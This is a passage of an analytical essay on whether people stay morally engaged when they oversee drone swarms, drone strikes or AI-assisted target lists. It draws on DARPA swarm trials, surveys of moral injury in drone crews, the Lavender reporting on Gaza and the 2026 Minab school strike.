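Adams and colleagues estimated workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, along with a microphone and a noise meter. Software converted the readings into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores reached that level. That is 3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal scores instead of all usable scores. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

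These scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of an earlier experiment for visual effort, which was probably one of the commander's heaviest demands. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and they replaced its bad readings with random values from a plausible range. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, because it raises heart rate. The true share of time in overload could be noticeably higher or lower than 3%.

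Faults and pressure seem to have contributed more to the overload than the number of robots. The longest spell of overload came while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to just 30 simulated vehicles. On the day DARPA's guests visited, 16% of scores were in overload during the 35 minutes they watched. After they left, the share fell to 5%, even though the team added 30 simulated vehicles to the 91 real ones.

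An average of 3% is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since if overload occurs mainly when something has gone wrong, it occurs when a supervisor is most likely to need her judgement. One commander recalled giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." They carried on, which may have been reasonable in an exercise but would be much harder to defend with civilians nearby.

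Success meant deploying the swarm and making progress on the mission. For the guests' visit, the team aimed to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible active for half an hour. The commander deployed 74 of the 91 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Adams and colleagues also tracked how many orders the commander gave and how many vehicles got in one another's way. They report no measure of harm to non-combatants.

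The non-combatants in the exercise were printed tags. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up whether it stood for a civilian, an enemy or a bomb, so the organisers had decided who was a civilian before the robots took off. Adams and colleagues accept that having to recognise real objects would lead to more errors and might increase the commander's workload. The commanders also had no live video, because in earlier exercises the pictures had been too poor to be very useful outdoors.

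### One order for sixty vehicles

Swarm researchers often aim for what Hunt and colleagues call "scale invariance", in which an operator can manage a swarm of any size because the interface hides the details of individual robots. Command by plays comes close to this. During the guests' visit, the commander issued a single tactic intended for almost sixty vehicles. If each vehicle had needed its own one-minute decision, the orders would have taken about an hour.

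The saving comes from making fewer judgements, and each one covers more possible harms. Suppose each vehicle has a 1% chance of meeting a situation in which a careful commander would have stopped it, such as a family sheltering in the building it is about to enter. If the chances are independent, an order to sixty vehicles has a

1 − 0.99^60 = 45%

chance of leading to at least one such situation. When the commander gives the order, she can't know which vehicle it will be, and she may never find out.

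Miller's exception for mass attacks would rarely cover such an order in a city, where civilians are likely to be present. A commander can still exercise moral judgement over a group of vehicles if she sets limits before they move, for example by putting a school off limits or requiring human approval before vehicles use force.

One of the two commanders said that running a mission plan involved little work, although "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences", so a low workload score can accompany a decision that matters a great deal. The same commander said that there was no real way to amend a plan in response to new information. Commanders had to create new tactics to deal with anything unexpected, and both said that selecting individual vehicles for those tactics added to their workload. The time saved by commanding a group may disappear when one case differs from the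 rest.

The clearest example came from an early shift that mixed real and simulated vehicles, in which the software sometimes assigned real drones to tasks meant for simulated ones. One commander knew that a mistake could endanger the safety crew, and had to stop commanding the swarm as a group and instead pick out the simulated drones in the launch area by hand and start only those. The commander named this as one of two situations that felt "red lined".

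That recollection is the closest thing to evidence of moral engagement in any of these trials, and it came up only because the researchers had asked about workload. Commanders rated their effort, stress and fatigue, but not how responsible they felt. Ratings taken during a shift also can't detect moral injury, which lasts long afterwards. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays, Porat and colleagues measured how well operators managed their drones, and Hunt and colleagues measured accuracy and effort. None of them tested ethical decisions, felt responsibility or whether operators detected harm to bystanders, so none can establish how overseeing more vehicles affects moral judgement.

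### How many drones a pilot may fly in the United States

US civil law limits the number of drones per pilot mainly through rules called Part 107. The version that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2016 barred a person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver (section 107.35). Most commercial operators also need a waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* (August 2026).

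In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight that would exist alongside Part 107. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would consider, case by case, plans to fly multiple drones. *Part 108 Explained*, a summary by the training company Pilot Institute, adds that a "flight coordinator" could monitor several drones at once without the formal certification that pilots of crewed aircraft need.

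The proposal is not yet law. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which was still under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The draft protects bystanders largely by restricting where drones may fly. The limits become stricter as the number of people below the route increases, and drones may not fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. A flight coordinator overseeing several aircraft would not have to spot such a crowd in time, because the operator could not lawfully plan a route over it.

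## Surveys and interviews with remote aircrew

Unlike the operators in those trials, the crews who fly armed Predator and Reaper drones sometimes have to kill people. Since 2010, researchers have surveyed and interviewed well over a thousand of them. A pilot and a sensor operator sit side by side, often on a different continent from their aircraft, and a mission intelligence coordinator works with them. The sensor operator aims the camera and keeps a laser on the target while the missile falls. A crew may watch one house or one person for days.

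These studies are the best evidence on whether people who kill through a screen stay morally engaged. But three crew members share one aircraft, whereas a supervisor of agents may oversee fifty alone.

### Moral injury and PTSD

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, used the term moral injury for the harm people suffer when someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. In 2009, the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues broadened the term to cover any serious violation of a person's moral beliefs, whether that person commits it, fails to prevent it, witnesses it or learns about it. Shay's definition covers a pilot whose commander lied about a target, while the broader one also covers a pilot who followed every rule and still believes the killing was wrong.

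Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who relive a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and remain tense or watchful long afterwards. A soldier can develop PTSD after an ambush in which he did nothing wrong, while a drone pilot can feel ashamed of a strike for years without having flashbacks. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, describe ordinary combat PTSD as a response to threat and the distress of drone crews as mainly moral. They add that remote crews often don't meet the diagnostic manual's requirement of exposure to trauma. This claim seems overstated, because the current manual counts repeated exposure through a screen when it is part of someone's job.

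Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator on US armed drones from 2007 to 2011, made the same distinction about himself. Enemark recounts in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that when an interviewer asked Bryant whether he had PTSD, he replied that his problem was "more moral injury". Lee notes in *The Distance Paradox* that Bryant had also disclosed a PTSD diagnosis, so one person can have both. Enemark worries that doctors may treat a moral objection as a symptom. A crew member who says a strike was wrong might then receive a diagnosis when he wanted somebody to consider whether he was right.

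### The US Air Force surveys

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 Air Force crew members online. Participants rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They met the symptom criteria for PTSD if they gave a rating of 3 or higher to at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance and two of heightened arousal. Forty-seven people (4.3%) met these criteria. For comparison, the paper cites rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment.

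None of the 17 items covers guilt, shame, or whether the person thinks they did something wrong. A crew member who can't forgive himself for a strike might report disturbing memories, but so might one who watched an allied patrol die and doesn't blame himself. The survey therefore can't show how common moral injury was.

The result also depends on the cutoff score. Requiring a total score of at least 50 out of 85 lowers the share at high risk of PTSD from 4.3% to 1.6%. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) used this stricter cutoff and reported on 1,094 crew members. The response rate and many of the participant numbers are the same or nearly the same in both papers, so they almost certainly describe one survey and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

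Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues later used a newer checklist and reported that 6.15% of participants met the symptom criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, 2019).

| Survey | Participants | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 670 | Total score of 50 or more | 5% |
| 2012 | 1,084 | Total score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
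| 2012 | 1,084 | Pattern of symptoms | 4.3% |
| Published in 2019 | 715, all exposed to a traumatic event | Pattern of symptoms, newer checklist | 6.15% |

The 2019 sample included only people who had seen at least one traumatic event as it happened. Excluding everyone who had seen none would probably raise the rate, so the last two rows do not show that the rate rose over time.

The 2019 survey is more useful for understanding moral engagement because the researchers asked participants what they had seen. According to *Combat and operational risk factors*, the more often participants had watched enemy forces kill bystanders, or had felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death, the more likely they were to meet the criteria. This held whether the risk to bystanders was expected or unexpected.

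In the 2012 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were also 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less, and people with more than two years in the job were 2.6 times as likely as newer crew. When Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues asked about the main sources of stress, crews named short staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, problems that night nurses and lorry drivers also have.

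### Who answers and what they admit

About 49% of eligible crew members took the 2012 survey. The PTSD rate among all eligible crew members would have been 2.1% if no nonparticipants had met the criteria, and 6.5% if nonparticipants had met them twice as often as participants. Participation was 57% in Air Combat Command, which had the most participants, but only 27% in special operations.

The direction of the bias is unclear. Crew members in distress may have welcomed a chance to report it, or they may have ignored the survey because they did not want to think about the subject. Avoiding reminders of trauma is a symptom of PTSD, so some people with the disorder may not answer a survey about traumatic events.

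Commanders sent mass emails inviting crews to take part. The survey did not ask for names, and the researchers promised that operational leaders would not see individual answers. But crew members could answer at their workstations during duty hours, and some may not have believed the promise. Aircrew with serious symptoms have reason to worry, because doctors can find them medically unfit to fly. The checklist also could not detect people who played down their symptoms.

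Medical records provide some evidence that drone operators are reluctant to seek help. Fewer than 1% were diagnosed with PTSD and treated for it, while 4.3% reported enough symptoms in the survey to meet its criteria for PTSD. Some of the gap may exist because it is easier to meet the criteria on a checklist than to receive a clinical diagnosis. Still, some crew members apparently reported symptoms on an anonymous website that they had not mentioned to a doctor. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers suggest in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* that the belief that drone pilots have an easy time could increase the stigma for those who don't.

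Surveys of serving crews also miss people who have quit, perhaps because of what they saw. Veteran Hub (2026), a Ukrainian organisation that supports veterans, interviewed 39 former drone operators between March and May 2026. Twelve of them had no combat experience before they worked with drones. Veterans have less reason to protect a military career, so their accounts may be franker. However, the study's standard questionnaire covered quality of life, not moral judgement.

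### Measuring moral injury directly

Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, asked about moral injury itself. About 370 people who worked with remotely piloted aircraft reported how often they had experienced 16 kinds of combat event through a screen, which the researchers call vicarious combat exposure. They also rated the support they got from colleagues and leaders, and completed a nine-item moral injury scale, which the researchers divided into witnessing wrongs, committing them and suffering betrayal.

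Exposure was about twice as strongly linked to moral injury as social support was. The links were strongest for events that involved non-combatants or gave people a sense of responsibility. Support from leaders was most closely related to feelings of betrayal, which fits Shay's definition. In separate interviews, ten RAF Reaper operators said that poor psychological training and intense scrutiny had contributed to their moral injury, along with what they had seen on screen.

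Colon Rivera and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their claim that vicarious exposure is "a powerful driver of Moral Injury". Participants reported their experiences and their moral injury in the same study, so those already troubled by guilt may have remembered more events or felt more responsible for them. The moral injury scale also includes questions about events that people regard as wrong, so it partly repeats the questions about exposure.

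Their finding that social support protects people is even less certain. The researchers ran 128 analyses. By chance alone, about six would show a statistically significant effect, either protective or the opposite. They found two to three times that many. But the analyses used the same people and overlapping measures, so one chance pattern could have appeared in many of them. In some results, support did not protect people in any simple way.

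The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a study of moral injury, PTSD, burnout and other conditions in remote crews, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The order suggests that legislators did not consider the existing surveys conclusive.

### The "PlayStation mentality"

In 2010 Philip Alston, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, warned that drones could encourage a "playstation mentality to killing". Enemark connects this fear to the "cubicle warriors" argument that screens make killing feel like a game. If that argument were right, crews would find the work game-like, react little to killing and rarely hesitate.

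Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown Predators and Reapers, interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone remotely. None thought that flying a drone was like playing a video game. More than 20% reported both positive and negative emotions about the same strike. They reacted most strongly to missions in which friendly troops were in danger or a strike harmed or nearly harmed bystanders.

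Crew members may have been reluctant to tell a senior officer that killing felt like a game, and Campo has an obvious interest in defending his profession. But three Ukrainian servicewomen whom Ward interviewed in *In war you can't start over* also rejected the comparison, though they were in a different war and had other reasons to do so. They had to make decisions in seconds while Russian forces hunted them, so unlike American crews they could be killed at work.

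Unlike rejecting the comparison, refusing to fire can have personal consequences. About 4% of Campo's crew members, or four or five people, had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and around half of them tried to hide this from their leaders. This is the most direct evidence from these crews about readiness to refuse, the fourth part of moral engagement. The attempts to hide it suggest that people expected refusal to count against them, and they also mean that official records would miss many refusals.

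It is hard to say whether 4% is low. Crews may seldom have received an order they had good reason to refuse, and some who opted out may have objected to killing in general rather than to that strike. Campo also spoke only to people who had killed at least once, which excludes anyone who refused from the start. A better test would compare how often crews refuse lawful and unlawful strikes in realistic simulations.

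### The distance paradox

For most of the twentieth century, aircrew attacked from increasing distances and saw less of their victims. Lee begins with James McCudden, a British fighter pilot who shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards in January 1918. By the Second World War, bomber crews flew at up to 25,000 feet and saw burning cities, not individuals. In 2003 the Royal Air Force (RAF) acquired a missile that crews could fire from more than 500 kilometres away.

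Reaper crews broke this pattern. They may be thousands of miles from a target, but their camera at full zoom gives them a view that Lee compares to McCudden's from 100 yards. They also see the aftermath more closely than McCudden did. Lee calls this combination of physical remoteness and visual closeness the distance paradox. He spent time with both RAF Reaper squadrons and conducted 90 interviews between 2016 and 2018. People were most affected by killing or by watching atrocities they were powerless to stop. One sensor operator watched a prisoner's beheading at work eighteen hours after he returned from helping on a school trip.

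Dave Blair, who flew Predators, and Karen House, who counselled Predator and Reaper crews, argue in *Avengers in Wrath* (2017) that psychological closeness depends on how clearly a crew can see someone and how long they watch. A clear picture shows a person's clothes and companions. After hours or weeks, the crew also knows when he prays, goes to market and plays with his children. Even killing skilfully requires some empathy, because a sensor operator who wants to hit a moving man has to imagine what the man will do when he hears the missile.

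In one reported case, a pilot who had children waited for hours until the target had walked far enough from his son for the crew to fire without hurting the boy. The boy survived and then went to his father's body. The pilot asked for another crew to take over. The wait is better evidence of moral engagement than the pilot's distress, because it shows that he noticed a particular child, gave weight to the child's life and delayed the strike because of it.

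Watching for a long time can restore the moral engagement that distance takes away, because it gives the crew more chances to notice someone whom a strike would harm, and time to discuss whether they should carry it out. Senior officers authorise strikes, so under Bandura's theory the crew would be intermediaries, who disengage most easily. But Blair and House found that crews who had enough information and felt safe discussing the morality of a strike reasoned carefully about it "during the quiet hours of watching a target".

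### When closeness makes no difference

Campo's interviews don't fit neatly with the account that long observation and clear video create psychological closeness, which makes killing harder to bear. Crew members who had tracked a target for a long time before a strike reacted much like those who had not, and high-definition video made no apparent difference to their reactions.

Blair and House's theory could explain the result. They think getting to know an ordinary soldier makes killing him more traumatic, while getting to know a man who tortures hostages can make killing him less traumatic. If long surveillance made some strikes harder and others easier, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Another possibility is that most of Campo's crews had seen enough of their targets that extra hours made little difference. Campo's results don't directly support either explanation, and Blair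 and House rely mostly on their experience with crews rather than systematic measurement.

The second half of their theory can also be read less favourably. Bandura lists the belief that victims deserve their fate as one of the ways people switch off self-condemnation. A crew that spends weeks learning about a man's crimes may be judging the strike on its merits, or it may be collecting reasons not to feel bad. Blair recalls a shouting match in an operations centre over whether a target was valid, which suggests that at least some of these judgements could have turned out differently.

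Closeness to a target does not guarantee moral engagement. McCudden disliked shooting a man who had not seen him, yet a few days later he wrote that another crew had deserved to die because they must have been lazy in training. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target* (Bellini, August 2026) reported on footage from a Russian exploding drone. Russian military channels celebrated the attack as a strike on enemy forces until independent monitors realised that the target was a young civilian. The pilot had 15 seconds to look at him before striking. The footage cannot show whether the pilot mistook him for a soldier, knew he was a civilian and did not care, or was following an order.

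Operators can also choose not to look. Dmytro Havinskyi, who hunted Russian soldiers with small drones until 2023, told Terajima for *You try not to look at the face* (2026) that he avoided looking at a soldier's face before the final shot because it "could stick with you". This supports Blair and House's view that a clear image has moral force, since he would not otherwise have needed to look away. It also shows how easily an operator can give up the closeness that a clear image provides. Havinskyi may have settled the moral question before he looked away, but an operator who always looks away may miss a soldier's surrender.

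### Whether distress is a sign of engagement

Distress can be treated as a sign of moral engagement because it depends partly on moral facts. Harm to bystanders stands out in Campo's interviews, the 2019 survey and the 2026 study of moral injury, as does a sense of responsibility in the latter two. We would not expect someone who approved only as a formality to react more strongly when a civilian dies. Xue and colleagues also describe preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt than those who only watch, although rates of PTSD may not differ. We would expect this difference in guilt if guilt depends on people's own part in an act.

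The case against treating distress as evidence of moral engagement begins with the crews' long hours and rotating shifts. About a third of the crew members in the 2012 survey reported at least moderate trouble sleeping, but night work disrupts sleep whatever people think about killing. People can also suffer from what they witness without making any decision, as the sensor operator who watched the beheading did. Even a pilot who approved a strike without thinking may feel guilty when he sees the result. His guilt would be evidence that he cares now, but not that he was morally engaged when he approved the strike.

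Distress may even weaken later moral engagement. Among the 47 people who met the PTSD criteria in the 2012 survey, 72% said they avoided thinking or talking about a stressful military experience, or having feelings about it. Someone who avoids these thoughts and feelings may find it harder to give the next target full moral attention. An employer who took distress as proof of a healthy conscience might therefore keep people at work after they could no longer give targets that attention.

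Calm is just as hard to interpret. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), nine leading Ukrainian drone pilots said that they sleep well and see their hits as necessary defence. They may have weighed the killing and concluded that defending their country justified it, in which case their sleep is what Blair and House would predict. Or they may have adopted the justification at the start and never thought about it again. They were also interviewed at a competition for top pilots, where people broken by the work were unlikely to appear.

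The test for ritual approval could help distinguish these possibilities. A researcher could show a calm pilot a soldier raising his hands in surrender, then ask the pilot what he would do and why. If the pilot would hold fire and can explain his reason, his calm is compatible with moral engagement. If he would fire, that suggests he is not morally engaged, however well he sleeps.

### From one aircraft to many

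Crews develop psychological closeness by watching one scene for a long time, and a supervisor of many agents doesn't have that opportunity. Suppose she has fifty video feeds and looks at each in turn for ten seconds, so that she returns to each feed every 500 seconds. If a child is in one of the scenes for 20 seconds, the chance that she sees the child is (20 + 10) / 500, or 6%. A crew with one feed has the child on its screen for the full 20 seconds. Software could alert the supervisor to the child, but she would then depend on it to recognise what matters, and she would know almost nothing else about the scene.

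A person who approves agents' actions alone from a queue would also lose the quiet hours in which crews reason about a strike, and would have no colleagues who saw the same events to reason with. In Campo's interviews, people in squadrons that did not usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional reaction to their first strike. This comparison can't prove that socialising helped, since squadrons differ in other ways.

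Overseeing many agents could plausibly reduce both distress and scrutiny. The supervisor might never learn enough about any individual to be troubled by a harm, and might approve actions that a crew would have questioned. A survey of her mental health would then show little distress, but only because she knew too little about the people affected. If an employer gave staff more agents and their reported distress fell, it would need seeded tests to find out whether this was because they had stopped scrutinizing the agents' actions.

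The opposite result is also possible. A supervisor may see the child only afterwards, in a recording, with her own approval in the log. This is a serious concern because, in the 2019 survey, a sense of shared responsibility for harm to bystanders predicted symptoms even when the risk was unexpected. Knowing that she could not have watched fifty feeds at once may not comfort her. She might also blame the employer who assigned her so many, which would be closer to moral injury in Shay's sense.

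In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) examines this problem among people who direct swarms of drones, mainly in disaster response. Drawing on work by Tine Molendijk and colleagues, Longo argues that a constant flow of information can give operators an illusion of control, which collapses when sensors fail or reports conflict. Something like this happened to the DARPA commander who was "flying blind" with position data half a minute old. Operators may also feel remorse for a death even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. If they come to doubt that the system's criteria are fair, such as those for deciding which casualties to help first, they may lose trust in the whole organisation.

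These warnings are plausible, but they come from a literature review, not from interviews with swarm operators. Longo also suggests that swarm displays could increase intimacy by showing people's bodily data up close, but that depends on the display. DARPA's commanders had no live video, and printed tags represented the civilians. An operator who monitors a casualty's heartbeat through one drone may become attached to that person, but an operator with a hundred icons probably won't.

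What a supervisor of many agents learns after her decisions may largely determine whether she feels too little about them or feels it too late. An employer could reduce her distress by never telling her how her approvals turned out, but then she could not learn which kinds of request she should have refused.

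## Investigations of people who approve decisions in bulk

Journalists have investigated how people approved long lists of decisions that a computer system had helped to prepare. The cases come from Gaza, the 2026 Iran war and an American health insurer. A drone crew may spend days on one target, but these people had many decisions to approve, much like a supervisor with a full approval queue. Unlike the volunteers in most of the experiments, they were deciding about real people.

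The systems in these cases mostly made recommendations. They flagged a man, a building or a medical bill, and a person decided what to do about it. None was an AI agent carrying out its own plan step by step. The cases are therefore evidence about mass approval and apply only indirectly to supervising autonomous agents.

### Twenty seconds a name

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. A second system tracked the people on the list so that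 the air force could bomb them at home, often with their families.

Abraham's sources said the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name or find out why the system had chosen it. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officer claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

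The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habit, but later reporting attributes it to more than one person. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up in +972 Magazine, which also published Abraham's investigation, credits the figure to "intelligence officers". Others may well have worked at the same speed, but nobody has published records that would show whether they did.

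If officers had given 20 seconds to every name on the list at its longest, the whole review would have taken

37,000 × 20 / 3600 ≈ 206 hours,

or about five working weeks for one person. This is only a way of picturing the scale. The list changed as the army moved the score at which someone became a target, and it is not known that officers reviewed every name, let alone that the army attacked everyone on the list.

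If "dozens a day" means fifty, reviewing the names at 20 seconds each takes 17 minutes. An officer who did nothing else for eight hours could have spent more than nine minutes on each name. The officer presumably had other duties, and commanders may have wanted the names at once, but on these numbers the length of the queue alone did not make 20-second decisions necessary.

The check also could not catch men whom the system had wrongly marked as militants. Officers looked for women because the armed groups had no female fighters, so a woman's name meant the system had made a mistake. Suppose 100 names include ten mistakes, one of them a woman. The check removes her and leaves nine mistakes among 99 men, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 9%. The 90% figure may also overstate the system's accuracy, since +972 Magazine reports that the army's criteria for who counted as a militant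 were loose.

This was not quite ritual approval as defined earlier, because a woman's name would have stopped it. But the approval did not depend on whether the man was a fighter, which determined whether the strike was moral.

The *Guardian* published the officers' testimony at the same time, in an article by McKernan and Davies (2024) that quotes one officer who trusted a statistical system more than a soldier grieving for a friend. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." Some detachment could have protected people in Gaza, because a reviewer who wants revenge is not a good judge of who should die. But it would have done so only if reviewers had used it to examine each name more carefully, and the same interviews describe people spending 20 seconds on a name.

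### The army's reply and the policy behind the list

Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position was that the data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions.

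Part of this reply is compatible with what the officers said, since a human who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision. The claim about independent examination is harder to reconcile with an order that excused officers from checking the intelligence. Either the written rules required more than officers did in practice, or one of the accounts is wrong. The orders would help show which, but the army has not released them.

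Several experts who spoke to +972 Magazine thought the attention to the machine was misplaced. Zach Campbell, who studies surveillance at Human Rights Watch, granted that the technology was a problem but stressed that the army's use of it was a matter of "human decisions". According to the officers, commanders lowered the bar for killing someone at home, raised the number of civilians they would accept killing in a strike, and decided that one mistake in ten was tolerable. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was therefore meeting the standard superiors had set, and a more conscientious officer would have had to exceed it.

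Those superiors had in effect made a single judgement about the whole batch. Miller allows this for a mass attack in which every attacker is a legitimate target. Lavender's list did not meet that condition, because the army's own sample had shown that some of the people on it weren't militants. The commanders also couldn't plead ignorance on Thompson's narrow reading of that excuse, because they knew roughly how many names were wrong, even if they didn't know which ones.

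The army's targeting systems do seem to have made a difference. +972 Magazine reports that they could generate more targets in a day than people could in a year. A policy of bombing tens of thousands of low-ranking suspects in their homes is hard to carry out if analysts must first find each of them by hand. The policy's loose standards, in turn, allowed the army to use so many of the targets the systems generated.

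According to Fortune, the officers said they rushed because the list was so long and most people on it were of such low importance. Only the first reason is about volume. The second is a judgement about how much care a person is owed before someone kills him. But a man of no military importance is also the one most likely to be on the list by mistake, so his case calls for more care. One officer called such people "garbage targets", on whom the army did not want to waste expensive guided bombs. Bandura would recognise the phrase as a way of making victims seem less than human.

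### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. Maven also works out which unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes how to carry out the strike.

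That morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. The US military had not formally accepted responsibility by September, though the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

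The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military.

According to press reports cited in a July letter from a group of senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), an analyst remarked in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The remark was in a tool that was not connected to the database planners used to draw up targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating that database.

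There was a later chance to catch the error. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

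Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the day or two before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes this as common practice and says a reviewer who saw an anomaly could have asked for software to compare satellite pictures taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Without older pictures, a reviewer who relied on the outdated file had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

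This failure differs from the 20-second check. If the file was wrong, a reviewer could have studied it for hours and still approved the strike, like the biologists whose agent returned a plausible average for the wrong reason. Extra time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look beyond the file at ordinary public sources, which showed a school.

### What investigators have established about Minab

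The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October 2026. Cohen reports that an independent officer submitted an initial version to Central Command in April. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. An official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. The official added that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

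Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a title that overstates the findings. The officials described several failures that compounded one another: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

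The claim about AI concerns Maven, which planners had used to cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. This resembles the form of automation bias in which people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

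Accounts also differ on what Maven did with the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended it as a target. In The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Both statements could be true if the software ranked or proposed sites from a list that people had compiled. EconoTimes also reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. His opinion is informed by knowledge of how the military works, but he was not reporting the inquiry's conclusion.

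The evidence indicates that American missiles hit the school and that the intelligence was years out of date. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had general warnings about the outdated intelligence and went ahead. The evidence does not establish that AI chose the school by itself or that somebody approved this target too fast. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long people spent approving each target. Many people had worked on the lists, some of them years earlier, and nobody outside the inquiry knows how long anyone looked at the entry for Minab.

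The decision most relevant to moral engagement is the one to bypass the warnings, which was apparently a judgement about a whole list. A warning that many entries need rechecking does not show a commander a school or the children in it, so little prompts the kind of concern that made a drone pilot wait for a boy to move away. But the general risk was clear. If only one target in 200 had changed its use since analysts last looked, a list of 1,000 would contain five such places. A commander in a hurry can know that and still find it easy to sign, because no one has yet identified the five.

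The Pentagon had also removed many of the people whose job was to think about those places. The Intercept (2026) reports that its centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The equivalent team at Central Command went from ten people to one, according to Erfan's summary, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. No one can be sure that a full team would have found the school, because others had reviewed the site without changing the database. But the people removed had a professional reason to ask who was inside a building, and little incentive to lengthen the list.

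If the inquiry blames whoever signed the final list, that officer could become a moral crumple zone for an organisation that ignored its own analyst for seven years. The opposite mistake is to spread the blame so widely that commanders who overrode a warning bear none of it.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. The changes will probably catch some errors and give staff a better reason to assume that an unflagged target is sound.

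### Fifty denials in ten seconds

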